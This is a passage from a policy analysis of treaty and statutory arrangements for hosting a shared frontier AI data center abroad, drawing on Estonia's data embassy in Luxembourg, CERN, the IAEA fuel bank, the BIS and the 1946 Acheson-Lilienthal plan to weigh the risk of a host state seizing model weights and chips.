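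The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, would have been an uncertain legal basis for Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. It covers buildings that a diplomatic mission uses for its work, along with the mission's own archives. A data embassy is a rented server room with no ambassador, and it holds the records of a whole state. A Luxembourg judge might have applied the convention anyway, but Estonia would have found out only after a dispute had begun. Two lawyers and a colleague at Baker Botts wrote in Bloomberg Law that relying on the diplomatic treaties alone "would be risky."

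### What Luxembourg promised

The *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* states in its preamble that the Vienna Convention is "not sufficient" for hosting data, and its ten articles add the provisions that the Convention lacks.

Article 1 defines the premises as a "dedicated data centre space" that Luxembourg provides. The rest of the building, probably including the generators and the cooling plant, is therefore outside the protected area, and the treaty doesn't mention electricity. Under Article 2, Luxembourg must hand over the space in full working condition, at a rent the two administrations agree on, and let Estonia's representative in.

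Article 3 bars every Luxembourg official, "whether administrative, judicial, military or police," from entering without Estonia's prior approval. Luxembourg may presume that approval only in a fire or another emergency that endangers safety and needs immediate action. The article also exempts the premises from search, requisition, attachment (a court freezing property) and execution (a court taking property to satisfy a judgment).

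Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licenses immunity from every form of legal process. Article 6 treats everything stored on the machines as inviolable Estonian state archives. The 1946 Convention leaves partly open whether a model's weights count as archives, but under Article 6's wording they would count as soon as the owners stored them on the site. Estonia may also use any encryption it chooses, and its communications get the same treatment as an embassy's.

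Unlike the 1946 Convention, the treaty doesn't expressly forbid expropriation, and it has no general ban on interference. It also has no article on people, so it doesn't protect the technicians who look after Estonia's servers, whereas an embassy's diplomats are immune from arrest. This gap matters because putting pressure on staff is probably the easiest way for a host to get the data.

The dispute procedure in Article 8 is better than most. Each state has two months to name an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If the panel is still incomplete after three months, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to fill the empty seats. A host that refuses to take part, as the United States did over the Palestinian mission in 1988, could delay the case but not block it, though three months is a long time if the host is already copying the disks.

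Either Estonia or Luxembourg can end their data embassy agreement without giving a reason, but the protection lasts for another 24 months. After that, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorized representative. If nobody can identify that person, Luxembourg must guard everything as it guards its own archives until a legal representative appears. The clause makes most sense if Estonia is occupied and a puppet government in Tallinn asks for the servers. Luxembourg would then have to decide who represented Estonia, much as Western governments did between 1940 and 1991, when most of them refused to recognize the Soviet annexation.

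Luxembourg's agreement with Estonia contains valuable promises about what Luxembourg's officials will not do. It applies Luxembourg's own law where international and EU law leave gaps, and nothing in it makes the data embassy Estonian territory. The Luxembourg government's page describes its data embassies as sovereign territory of the countries that own the data, which is an exaggeration, since even an ordinary embassy stands on the host's territory.

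### Hosting by treaty and hosting by statute

Monaco copied the idea in a July 15, 2021 agreement with Luxembourg. It needed a site abroad because the usual security advice is to keep two storage sites 120 kilometers apart, and Monaco covers about two square kilometers. Luxembourg now hosts a duplicate of Monaco's government cloud in the town of Bissen, with guarantees modeled on Estonia's.

A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep data in designated cloud centers in Bahrain under their own country's law, subject to case-by-case approval. For example, Swiss law can govern data on servers in Bahrain, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026). No treaty is needed, so a customer can start much sooner.

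Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law combines the two approaches. The country's communications regulator, CST (2025), consulted on it from April 14 to May 14, 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describes three kinds of hub. A private hub is for a foreign government's exclusive use, and an extended hub is for a foreign operator whose government vouches for it. Both need an agreement between the two states, and for a private hub that agreement would also set the immunities. In a virtual hub, a cloud provider simply designates the law of a customer's home country, and that country's courts get exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content.

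The law was apparently still a draft in late 2026. The law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists it as not yet in force, and *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, a July 2026 survey by the consultancy DGA Group, does not include it among the new Saudi instruments. The law may have been meant partly to attract hardware. According to Computer Weekly, analysts thought embassy status for foreign computers would help Saudi Arabia get AI chips that American export controls had kept from it.

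| Arrangement | Legal basis | How the host can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg | Treaty | Written notice; protection continues for 24 months |
| Foreign customers in Bahrain | Bahraini statute | Repeal or amend the statute |
| Saudi private and extended hubs | Draft statute plus an agreement with the guest state | Cabinet decision; protection continues for the period in the agreement |
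| Saudi virtual hubs | Draft statute plus official approval | Cabinet decision; protection continues for 120 days |

*Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*, a law firm's summary on Mondaq, gives the periods for the Saudi hubs. The cabinet could end any of these arrangements to protect national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations with the guest country ceased. In a virtual hub, the authorities could also act against content if they reasonably thought hosting it might harm the kingdom or another state. That exception would hardly matter for a payroll database, but it would immediately apply to a model that can find flaws in other countries' software.

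If Luxembourg broke its agreement with Estonia, Estonia could bring a claim under international law before a tribunal. Luxembourg's courts also put treaties above later statutes, so its parliament couldn't override the agreement just by passing a new law. Bahrain could repeal its law without breaking a promise to another state, unless it had made one separately. The customer would then have to rely on its contract, on Bahrain's courts, or perhaps on an investment treaty that provides only monetary compensation. Israel's treatment of UNRWA shows how quickly a legislature can remove protection that depends on national law.

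The statute has some value as a deterrent, because repealing it would alarm all the host's customers at once, while withdrawing from a treaty would upset only one guest. A country with a large hosting business therefore puts more of *H* at risk in the earlier inequality. But the deterrent works only while that business is large compared with what the host could seize, and a single frontier AI project could be worth more than all the other customers together.

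### From backup copies to running AI

Only a few states have formal data embassies. The consultancy Gartner forecasts that at least 15 percent of nations in volatile regions will have agreements for them by 2029 (Davison, 2026, *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*). Much of the recent interest is in computing power. At Davos in January 2026, the Emirati company G42 launched Digital Embassies, a product for governments that want to run AI on machines abroad under their own law (Gulf News, *G42 unveils Digital Embassies to let nations deploy AI with full control*).

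At the same meeting, the Malaysian digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said data embassies are attractive because a country short of water and electricity can put its data center in a country with a better supply. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the Swiss state secretary Alexandre Fasel called for a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies," so that governments wouldn't have to negotiate every agreement from scratch. Switzerland would like to be one of the host countries.

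The World Economic Forum published its framework in May 2026, with the consultancy Bain. It is a guide for negotiators and binds nobody, but some of its suggestions would fit an AI treaty well:

- The host permits end-to-end encryption and no intermediary holds a key.
- Operators log every request by the host for access or data, and an independent body such as a joint commission reviews the records.
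- The guest can move its data and workloads elsewhere, and practices doing so.
- For set periods, the host can't cut the guest's access because its own demand has surged.

Cathy Li, who runs the Forum's AI center, said at Davos that many countries have decided to keep training and training data at home and let inference cross borders. Most members of a jointly held data center would instead send training, the most valuable step, abroad, where the finished weights would first exist.

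The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), also from May, is more cautious. The London institute sorts the arrangements into four tiers: keeping backups, restarting essential systems from abroad, running public services when the administration at home can't, and using AI computing that a state can't build itself. It considers only the first tier relatively well established. In the fourth, it warns, the host's legal guarantees may not be enough, because the host doesn't fully control chip embargoes, the cloud provider's access or the allocation of computing time. It adds that governments know how to respond to an attack on an embassy, whereas a disruption at a data center might be a political act or just a fault. A host could therefore disrupt a data center deliberately and blame the power grid.

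### Whether the label promises too much

In *Data embassies*, Nighat (2026), a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, sees the model as a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control. Even Estonia relied on Microsoft, Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia, and the Saudi version would run on American chips and cloud software. Nighat suspects "sovereignty washing," since governments with a treaty to point to might stop asking who controls the technology.

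Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham takes the opposite view in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). Rachovitsa argues that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its territory if it combines tailored international law with the right technology. This seems correct for Estonia's backups. Estonia owns the servers and controls the encryption, so Dell cannot read the data on a machine just because it built the machine. The argument is weaker for a running AI model, where the law has to provide the protection that Estonia gets from encryption.

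Nighat's point about suppliers is stronger where a cloud company operates the machines. The American Cloud Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data that a provider under American jurisdiction controls, wherever the servers are. TechCentral's *US pushes back as the world tries to keep data out of its reach* (2026) reported on November 30 that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told American diplomats to push back against foreign concerns about the law. A treaty with Luxembourg doesn't bind the United States or an enemy of the host. In March 2026, drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf, where several governments are trying to market themselves as safe places to host data.

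Jovan Kurbalija, a specialist in digital diplomacy, objects to the word "embassy" because a protected data vault doesn't represent a country or negotiate for it. Fasel and e-Estonia more or less agree. The difference also affects how well the vault is protected. Embassies are safe partly because nearly every state has some, so a government that storms one puts its own diplomats in danger. Under a one-way hosting agreement, the host has nothing comparable at risk. The Tony Blair Institute suggests two-way arrangements between allies, which would restore some reciprocity, though two countries could hardly each host the other's only frontier cluster.

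The most important difference is how much the host would gain from a seizure. If Luxembourg seized Estonia's servers, it would have encrypted copies of registers whose originals were still in Tallinn. It could use almost none of their value and would deny Estonia very little, so both *uV* and *D* are close to zero. The eight years without incident since 2018 are therefore weak evidence of how Luxembourg would treat the only copy of a leading model. The partners could make their site more like Estonia's by keeping an encrypted copy of the weights in each member country. That would protect them from losing the model in a seizure, but it would not prevent the host from obtaining it.

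### What a treaty for a jointly held AI site would have to add

The 2017 agreement would be a good first draft, but it covers only one guest state, and a single representative in Tallinn decides who may enter and who collects the equipment. With nine owners, the treaty has to name the body that consents to entry and receives the equipment, and exclude the host from the vote if the host is a member. It also needs an equivalent of the occupation clause, in case two rival governments claim the same member's share.

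The emergency exception needs narrowing, because a government that wanted to enter could claim, perhaps correctly, that a powerful model is an emergency that endangers safety. The partners could limit presumed consent for entry to cases of fire, flood or injury, and send international inspectors to address fears about the model itself. The protected area should also include the site's generators, cooling plant, substation and cable entries, and the staff need immunity for their official acts.

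The treaty needs a separate article on electricity. Estonia's server room uses very little power, but the 470-megawatt system in the Centre for Future Generations' plan would draw more than half as much as all of Luxembourg uses on average. The article should therefore specify how many megawatts the host will supply and what happens in a shortage, when the host would have to choose between the project and its own households. Independent meters would help show whether a power cut was accidental.

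Leaving would be a much bigger operation than collecting some servers. At 36 superchips to a rack, the 200,000 in that plan fill about 5,600 racks. Saudi Arabia would allow a virtual hub 120 days to leave, so the owners would have to remove 46 racks a day. Trucks could carry that many, but the racks would also need another data center to go to. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to equip its first Memphis data center, which was in an existing factory and had about a quarter as many AI chips. A period of 24 months is more realistic, provided the host has to keep the power on and waive its export rules throughout. The supplier state would also have to approve the move in advance, since American re-export rules can apply when a chip moves from one foreign country to another.

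Members can send the weights out over a cable in hours, so for the weights the treaty mainly needs to grant a right to erase the copies left behind. Estonia can wipe its own disks whenever it likes, but in a joint project, a member that disabled the chips would be destroying its partners' property. The treaty therefore has to specify how many members must agree and what entitles them to act, such as a forced entry or a long unexplained power cut. The host should also accept in advance that carrying out such a decision is not a crime. Otherwise, a technician who erased the weights during an armed seizure could go to prison for sabotage, and the partners would be unwise to count on anyone doing it.

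## What CERN, the IAEA and the Bank for International Settlements show about neutral seats

Three international organizations have been in neutral countries for much longer than Estonia's servers have been in Luxembourg. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which belongs to central banks, opened in Basel in 1930. CERN settled in Geneva in the 1950s, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and promotes civilian nuclear technology, has been based in Vienna since 1957. Neither Switzerland nor Austria has ever seized their property. As with the UN's offices, how reassuring this is for the partners in an AI project depends on what the hosts could have gained from a seizure and whether anyone else managed to take any of the property.

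### CERN: a laboratory with little worth stealing

After the Second World War, European physicists wanted accelerators that none of their countries would pay for alone. Governments were willing to fund atomic energy, but Kowarski, a physicist who helped to plan CERN, writes in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (1961) that it also "invited security-mindedness and separatism." He says the founders therefore chose high-energy particle physics, which was close enough to nuclear power to attract money but avoided uranium fission, which governments wanted to keep secret.

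The planners then had to choose a city. In 1952 they sent the same questionnaire to the authorities at four possible sites: Copenhagen, Arnhem in the Netherlands, Longjumeau near Paris, and Geneva. The member governments picked Geneva that October. Some experts had wanted to build CERN around an existing national center, notably in Copenhagen, but a new site made it clearer that the laboratory belonged to no single country. Geneva was also central and already had several international organizations, and Switzerland had stayed out of the war. The canton's voters approved the plan in a June 1953 referendum, by 16,539 votes to 7,332.

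CERN's founders made the project nearly harmless before they looked for a host. The founding convention rules out "work for military requirements" and obliges CERN to publish its results. An AI project could also move to Geneva, but it couldn't copy this solution, because the partners want to share the same capability that a host would want to take.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) bars Swiss officials from entering CERN without the director-general's consent and makes CERN's property immune from requisition and expropriation. Its protections resemble those in the 1946 UN Convention. If the two sides can't agree on a revision, either can end the agreement with two years' notice. In 1973 they exchanged letters, which the Federal Council also publishes, clarifying that the protections cover CERN's underground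 installations.

Under Article 26, however, nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's right to take all useful precautions in the interest of its own security. If it takes such precautions, it has to contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures to protect CERN's interests, but it doesn't need CERN's permission to act. The 1946 Convention has no such exception. The clause seems to be standard in Switzerland, since its 1987 agreement with the BIS repeats it almost word for word. The BIS's *Host Country Agreement between the Bank for International Settlements* shows that Britain made an exception for its national security in similar terms when the bank opened an office in London in 2021.

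A jointly held data center in Switzerland would probably come with this exception unless the partners negotiated it away. Switzerland has had little reason to use it against CERN, a particle physics laboratory, but a government could plausibly regard a very capable model as a security matter as soon as it arrived. CERN can take a dispute to a three-member tribunal, but Switzerland would already have taken its precautions by then.

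Swiss employees of CERN also remain liable for military service, except those on a short agreed list. In a mobilization, the director-general may ask for deferrals but has no right to them. Under the same terms, a host state could lawfully call up some of a data center's technicians in a crisis, when the partners would most want them at work.

CERN has two host states because its site crosses the border between Switzerland and France. No other international organization is in this position, according to CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors’ personnel* (2010). The two governments set out the rules in the Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965). Each country's law applies on its own side of the border, and its officials may act only on that side, with exceptions for urgent police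 and rescue work. Along a marked stretch of the border, CERN may not build above ground within ten meters of the line in France or two meters in Switzerland unless both governments agree. Each country's civil or military authorities may also take any measures they judge necessary for that country's security.

The United Nations' *Agreement between the Swiss Federal Council, the Government of the French Republic* (2016) later added rules for emergencies at CERN. After a serious accident or fire that endangers people or a host's security, the host's emergency teams may enter without asking, because the treaty treats the director-general's consent as given. CERN normally directs the operation, but a host that considers its own security in danger takes command. It must consult CERN about methods and consider the effect on the equipment. These rules are sensible for a site with radioactive parts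 and tunnels a hundred meters underground. In an AI data center, the same wording would let a host lawfully take command after any serious accident that it judged a threat to its security.

Having two hosts limits what either can do alone. CERN's largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, runs in a 27-kilometer ring under France and Switzerland, and most of its electricity comes from the French grid. Either country could stop the collider but would need the other to operate it. A data center on a border would have less of this protection, because a large cluster usually runs many copies of a model, and each host would probably find a complete copy on its own side.

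CERN uses about 1.3 terawatt-hours of electricity in a normal year of operation, an average of roughly 150 megawatts. That is a third of what the Centre for Future Generations' system would draw. When France ran short of electricity in the autumn of 2022, CERN agreed to stop its accelerators two weeks early and to cut its running time in 2023 by 20 percent. Physicists could wait for their data, but partners who believed they were racing another AI project would find such a request much harder to accept and might suspect the host's motives.

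### Russia's removal from CERN

CERN's biggest political dispute in recent years was over a participant, Russia. The country was never a member, but CERN had formally cooperated with Soviet and then Russian physicists since 1967, according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN suspended Russia's observer status on March 8, 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine.

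CERN's cooperation agreements with outside countries normally renew every five years unless one side gives at least six months' notice. In December 2023 the CERN Council, where member governments vote, decided to let the agreements with Russia and Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). The Russian agreement ended on November 30, 2024. The Council made an exception for an international nuclear research institute at Dubna, near Moscow. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable."

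Switzerland and France joined in this decision as two of 23 members and took no separate action as host states. Swiss neutrality gave the Russian institutes no right to stay, and the equipment they had helped to build remained underground near Geneva. As in the Eurodif dispute, one participant lost access to a shared facility while the others kept using it. A country that expects to fall out with the other members one day should therefore pay more attention to a project's voting rules than to its location.

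A government that seized the whole of CERN would gain little. The collider cost more than 4 billion Swiss francs, but it needs thousands of specialists to run, and CERN publishes its measurements anyway. The purchase price is therefore a poor guide to *V*, the term in the earlier inequality for the asset's value to someone who seizes it.

### Vienna: the IAEA's offices and records

Austria declared permanent neutrality in October 1955, after the four powers that had occupied it since the war withdrew their troops. Two years later, the new IAEA needed a headquarters that both Washington and Moscow would accept, and Vienna suited them both. Under the agreement that Austria signed in December 1957, the agency controls its own premises, and Austrian officials need its director general's consent to enter. If the electricity supply is interrupted, Austria must treat the agency's needs as equal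 in importance to those of its own essential government services. An agreement for a shared data center could include the same clause, but the host state would find it much harder to honor, because a large data center uses far more electricity than an office complex.

The IAEA keeps its offices and inspection records in Vienna, and its laboratories at Seibersdorf, south of the city, analyze small samples of uranium and plutonium. It has no large stock of nuclear fuel at either site. The records are probably the most valuable thing it keeps there, since they include confidential details of many countries' nuclear plants, and a foreign government can obtain information without entering the building. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had intercepted telephone calls between the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, and Iranian diplomats while looking for grounds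 to have him replaced. Austria had kept all its promises to the agency, but they didn't bind the American intelligence services.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

When the IAEA acquired a large stock of nuclear material, it stored it more than 4,000 kilometers from Vienna, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, in northeastern Kazakhstan. The agency's fuel bank there holds low-enriched uranium for countries whose normal fuel supply fails for political reasons. With this reserve to fall back on, countries have less need to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

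The IAEA's fuel bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, about enough for the full core of one large reactor. Donors gave $150 million to set it up and run it for 20 years. A third came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, with backing from the investor Warren Buffett. Most of the rest came from the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway.

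The IAEA owns the uranium, but under the host agreement of August 2015, Kazakhstan stores and guards it, and the plant follows Kazakh safety law. EuroHPC also separates ownership from possession of its supercomputers. The agency's director general decides whether to release fuel, using criteria that the member governments fixed in advance, so a country that needs fuel doesn't have to win a vote among governments that may dislike it. The buyer pays the market price so that the agency can refill the store.

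Kazakhstan volunteered to host, although it belongs to a military alliance led by Russia and is not a neutral state. But it has a good record with dangerous material. In 1994 it let the United States remove about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the same plant.

It also has little reason to take the fuel. Making 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium requires roughly 900 tonnes of natural uranium, which Kazakhstan, the world's largest producer, mines in about two weeks. Kazakhstan also has no enrichment plant, and the stock would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb. The stock is enriched to just under 5 percent and contains about 4.5 tonnes of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for one bomb, so with further enrichment the stock could in principle supply more than a hundred. In the inequality, *u*,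 the share of the value that the host can use, is low because the host lacks the machinery that would make the asset dangerous. For an AI project, the closest equivalent would be to store encrypted weights in a country with few chips to run them.

Getting the fuel out of Kazakhstan is a bigger problem than guarding it, because the country has no access to the open sea. The IAEA therefore signed transit agreements with Russia in 2015 and China in 2017. The first fuel to arrive, from the French company Orano in October 2019, crossed Russia by rail. With two routes, neither neighbor can block a shipment alone, but if both refused, the IAEA couldn't deliver its fuel. Partners in a shared data center would have the same difficulty getting their chips out of a landlocked host state.

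The fuel bank has faced serious instability once, in January 2022, when protests in Kazakhstan turned violent and some 2,500 troops from the Russian-led alliance entered at the president's request. The troops left within two weeks, and nothing happened to the uranium. This is mildly encouraging, but they had come to protect the government and had no interest in the fuel. Russia has its own 120-tonne reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which it has promised to release at the IAEA's request.

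If Kazakhstan took the fuel, the agency could buy more. The loss would be less than a hundredth of the cost of the superchips in the Centre for Future Generations' plan, and Kazakhstan would gain no lasting advantage over other countries. A host state that seized the only copy of a leading AI model would cause a greater loss and gain a lasting advantage.

### The bank with immunity in war

Governments created the BIS to handle the reparations that Germany owed after the First World War. They chose Basel as a compromise. It had good railway connections to France and Germany, and Switzerland had no stake in the reparations. Belgium had wanted the bank in Brussels and signed with a reservation, according to *International Bank* (1929), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Dominion.

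The bank's founders took unusual care to protect it from Swiss law. The *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) makes the bank's property and deposits immune "in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and limits on exporting gold. The bank's statutes also prevail over any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland promised six governments, including those of Germany, France and Britain, not to repeal or amend the charter without their agreement.

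A treaty for a jointly held data center could copy this by requiring the host to enact the site's charter as national law and promise each partner not to change it unilaterally. The host's parliament could still break the promise, as Israel's did with UNRWA, but it couldn't present the change as a purely domestic matter.

Immunity in Basel didn't cover all of the BIS's assets, because the bank kept gold in other central banks' vaults. In a 1936 protocol, reprinted in the BIS's basic texts, governments extended the protection to assets that any other institution holds on the bank's behalf. Sixteen governments signed, including Britain, France, Italy and Japan, but not Germany. An AI project could use similar wording to protect copies of its weights that members hold.

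The Bank for International Settlements' 1987 agreement with Switzerland makes the bank's buildings inviolable whoever owns them, and its archives and data media inviolable wherever they are. Business partners can still sue the bank over banking transactions and enforce a final judgment, so an organization can accept ordinary commercial lawsuits without giving up its protection against the state. But unlike the 1930 charter, the agreement contains Switzerland's security exception.

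### The Czechoslovak gold

German troops occupied Prague on March 15, 1939. Much of Czechoslovakia's gold was already in London, apparently out of their reach. The Bank of England stored part of it in the name of the BIS, which held it for the Czechoslovak National Bank. Within days, German officials forced the National Bank's directors to order the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank.

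The BIS carried out the order. According to the Bank of England's internal history of the period, the Bank's chief cashier received a request on March 21 to move about £5.6 million in gold from the BIS's No. 2 account to its No. 17 account. The Bank of England was fairly sure that No. 2 was the Czechoslovak account and believed that No. 17 was the Reichsbank's. It made the transfer the same day. By the end of the month, about £4 million of the gold had gone to the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and London buyers had taken the rest.

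The governor of the Bank of France had proposed a joint protest to the president of the BIS. Montagu Norman, governor of the Bank of England and a director of the BIS, refused because he thought directors would endanger the bank if they tried to influence its president's decisions for political reasons. His argument had some merit, since central banks would be unlikely to leave gold with an institution whose directors could block a customer's order because they disliked the customer's government. But the order in this case came from a city under military occupation.

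British ministers believed they could not stop the Bank of England from obeying the BIS. On June 5 the chancellor of the exchequer told the House of Commons that the protocols of 1930 and 1936 barred the government from doing so.

The directors in Prague had also signed an order for about 27 tonnes of gold that the National Bank kept at the Bank of England in its own name, without this immunity. Britain froze Czechoslovak accounts, so that gold stayed where it was. Britain's power over foreign property on its soil saved this part of the reserves, while immunity helped Germany get the other part.

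The British government, one of the founders of the BIS, stopped observing the bank's promised wartime immunity in full as soon as Britain itself was at war. In September 1939 the Treasury told the Bank of England to consult it before acting on any BIS order, and to refuse any that seemed likely to help the enemy. Norman objected that this contradicted the usual reading of the treaties, but the government went ahead. Orders on behalf of neutral countries could still go through once the Treasury was satisfied about who owned the gold.

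Czechoslovakia lost more than 45 tons of gold in 1939 and 1940. It received its share of the gold the Allies recovered only in 1982, after American pressure had blocked the return for decades, according to Michalek's *The Tripartite Commission and the Czechoslovak Monetary Gold*.

The BIS evidently regarded other places as safer than Switzerland for its own gold. Between June 1938 and August 1939 it shipped 116 tonnes of gold, more than 90 percent of it to New York, according to the BIS's *Note on gold shipments and gold exchanges* (1997). It also avoided some shipments by swapping gold in one vault for gold in another. From May to October 1940 the bank operated from a hotel in Château-d'Oex, away from the exposed border.

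Neutrality during the Second World War nearly led to the abolition of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). According to its own history, the bank accepted 3.7 tonnes of gold from the Reichsbank that Germany had looted from the Belgian and Dutch central banks, and returned it in 1948. In July 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which planned the postwar monetary system, called for the bank's abolition "at the earliest possible moment," but European central bankers saved it. Switzerland had protected the BIS throughout, and the threat came from governments that no longer trusted it.

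### When a key-holder is under duress

The gold's rightful owner sent the order from Prague in the correct form, and nobody with the power to stop it asked whether the owner was free to refuse. Threshold key sharing has the same weakness. A computer can check that a member's share is genuine but not whether someone is threatening the official who holds it. An army that occupies a member's capital may therefore get a working share.

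Under MacAskill's plan, a coercer would need six of the nine shares, whereas in 1939 one signature was enough. This is an improvement, although a host that is also a member starts with one share. A low threshold for pausing the site makes coercion easier, because if two members can pause it, an occupier who controls the host's share needs the help of only one other member.

Partners could also make a stolen share useless. If one of nine members is occupied, the other eight can jointly draw a new curve that leads back to the same key and give each other new points on it. The occupier's old point doesn't fit the new curve, so it can't be combined with the new points. At least six of the eight have to take part, as in a decryption, and at least four must erase their old points. That leaves at most five old points, including the occupier's, which is one fewer than decryption requires.

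Deciding when to do this is harder. Norman's worry applies here too, because members could use the procedure to lock out a partner they merely disliked. It would be safer to define the trigger in the treaty, such as a foreign army in the member's capital, and to suspend the member's voting rights until a legitimate government returns, without giving them to anyone else. Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg already does something similar for servers.

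A delay would also help. The Bank of England moved the gold within a day, before anyone could organize an objection. The partners could require a three-day wait before anyone exports the weights or changes who controls them. Automatic cluster restarts couldn't wait that long, so the rule would have to exempt them.

The two Czechoslovak accounts also suggest that immunity should have a limit, because a host with no power to intervene can't help an owner under duress. The treaty could let the host freeze a suspicious transfer for a few days, provided it gained no access to the weights and the other members could lift the freeze.

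### What stood at each seat

| Site | What is there | What a captor would gain | Hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, Geneva | Accelerators and open research | Very little | Members ended cooperation with Russia |
| IAEA, Vienna | Offices, inspection records, small samples | Other countries' nuclear secrets | The United States reportedly tapped its chief's calls |
| Fuel bank, Oskemen | 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium | Fuel for one reactor, or bomb material after further enrichment | Unrest and foreign troops in 2022 |
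| BIS, Basel | Offices and account records, with gold in vaults elsewhere | Little gold, but influence over transfers | A coerced order in 1939 |
| Jointly held AI data center | Chips and finished weights | A working model and the means to run it | None yet |

Each of the existing sites lacks something needed to profit from seizing it. CERN does no military research, the country hosting the IAEA fuel bank has no enrichment plant, and the BIS kept its gold in other countries. A frontier data center, however, would have both the model weights and enough chips to run them in the same building.

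A theft of model weights would also be harder to remedy than a theft of gold. Czechoslovakia knew how much gold was missing, and the Allies could recover bars and divide them among the owners, but no treaty could guarantee the recovery of every copy of a model.

The neutral seats are better evidence about where to put a joint project's offices than its machines. A secretariat, its records and its inspectors would be much like the IAEA in Vienna, which Austria has had little reason to disturb in almost seventy years. The partners could put them in a neutral city and choose sites for the machines separately, trying to ensure that no single host has everything it needs to run the model.

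## Spreading the data center across several countries

The partners can spread the machines across several countries so that no single host has them all. American planners developed this idea for nuclear plants in 1946. For AI, it protects computing power well but can make the model's weights less safe, because each site may need its own copy.

### The 1946 plan for nuclear plants

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a commission to propose international controls on atomic energy. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, asked five consultants to help prepare the American position. They were led by David Lilienthal, who ran a federal electricity agency, and included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The State Department published their plan in March as *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

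Under the plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The consultants didn't think the Authority could defend a plant against the country around it, because a UN guard could be "little more than a token." They proposed spreading the plants across countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, the others would have "similar facilities and materials situated within their own borders." The charter would fix the locations of the plants and materials so that the balance would survive even if the UN collapsed.

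Seizing such a plant would also warn the other nations. No country could lawfully run one, so taking it would be "a clear signal of warlike intent," and the others could respond alone or together. An armed seizure of an AI site would give the same warning, but a host that secretly copied the weights would give no warning.

The consultants also recommended two precautions in case the balance failed. The Authority should keep its stockpiles as small as sensible engineering allowed and, where practicable, contaminate ("denature") its fuel so that nobody could readily use it in a bomb. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the UN that June, warned that the public had overestimated denaturing, and a quarter of a century later engineers had still not shown that it worked. The advice to keep stockpiles small has proved more useful, and it also applies to copies of a model.

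Reactors would produce large amounts of heat and electricity, which the Authority would want to sell where people needed them. But building the plants in those places might not give a good strategic balance between countries, and the consultants admitted that they had no easy answer. A joint AI project would have the reverse problem, because it would use electricity instead of producing it, and so would have an economic reason to put its machines in the few countries where electricity is cheap.

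The balance would also take years to build, and until then the plants would stay in the United States. The consultants reassured Americans that if the plan broke down during the transition, their country would be "in a favorable position." Every other country would have to accept the risk that the plan would fail while the plants were still in the United States. Partners in an AI project would face a similar risk if the first large cluster were built in America and the others later.

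### The quarrel over quotas

By 1949 most members of the UN commission had turned the idea into a system of national quotas. Six powers discussed it in ten closed meetings between August and October, and the summary records are in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949). The treaty would set each country's share of plants and fuel, so that the agency's staff couldn't favor anyone. The rule was that no nation should gain a military advantage by seizing facilities "within or adjacent to" its territory. Adjacency would matter for AI too, because a site in Canada adds little to the balance if the partners fear the United States.

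The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, objected that the plants would have to stand on some nation's territory, and that ownership by the agency "would not really alter" the host's ability to establish some control. John Hickerson, for the United States, replied that ownership still mattered, because a nation that ran its own plants could secretly hoard fuel or design the plants so that fuel could be removed quickly. Both arguments are sound. A change of owner doesn't prevent the host from openly seizing a plant, but an international staff would make it harder for the host to prepare in secret.

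Tsarapkin's colleague Yakov Malik objected to the quotas for a different reason. The plan limited fuel production to what working plants needed. Malik had not heard of any such plants in Britain, Canada or France, and concluded that the rule would give the Americans a monopoly. He exaggerated, because the plan also allowed fuel for new plants once the agency and the country concerned had definitely decided to build them. But quotas that follow existing demand do favor the country that is ahead. The Soviet Union had proposed quotas of its own in 1948, when its delegate Andrei Vyshinsky called for sharing out raw materials and fuel among countries as an alternative to international ownership.

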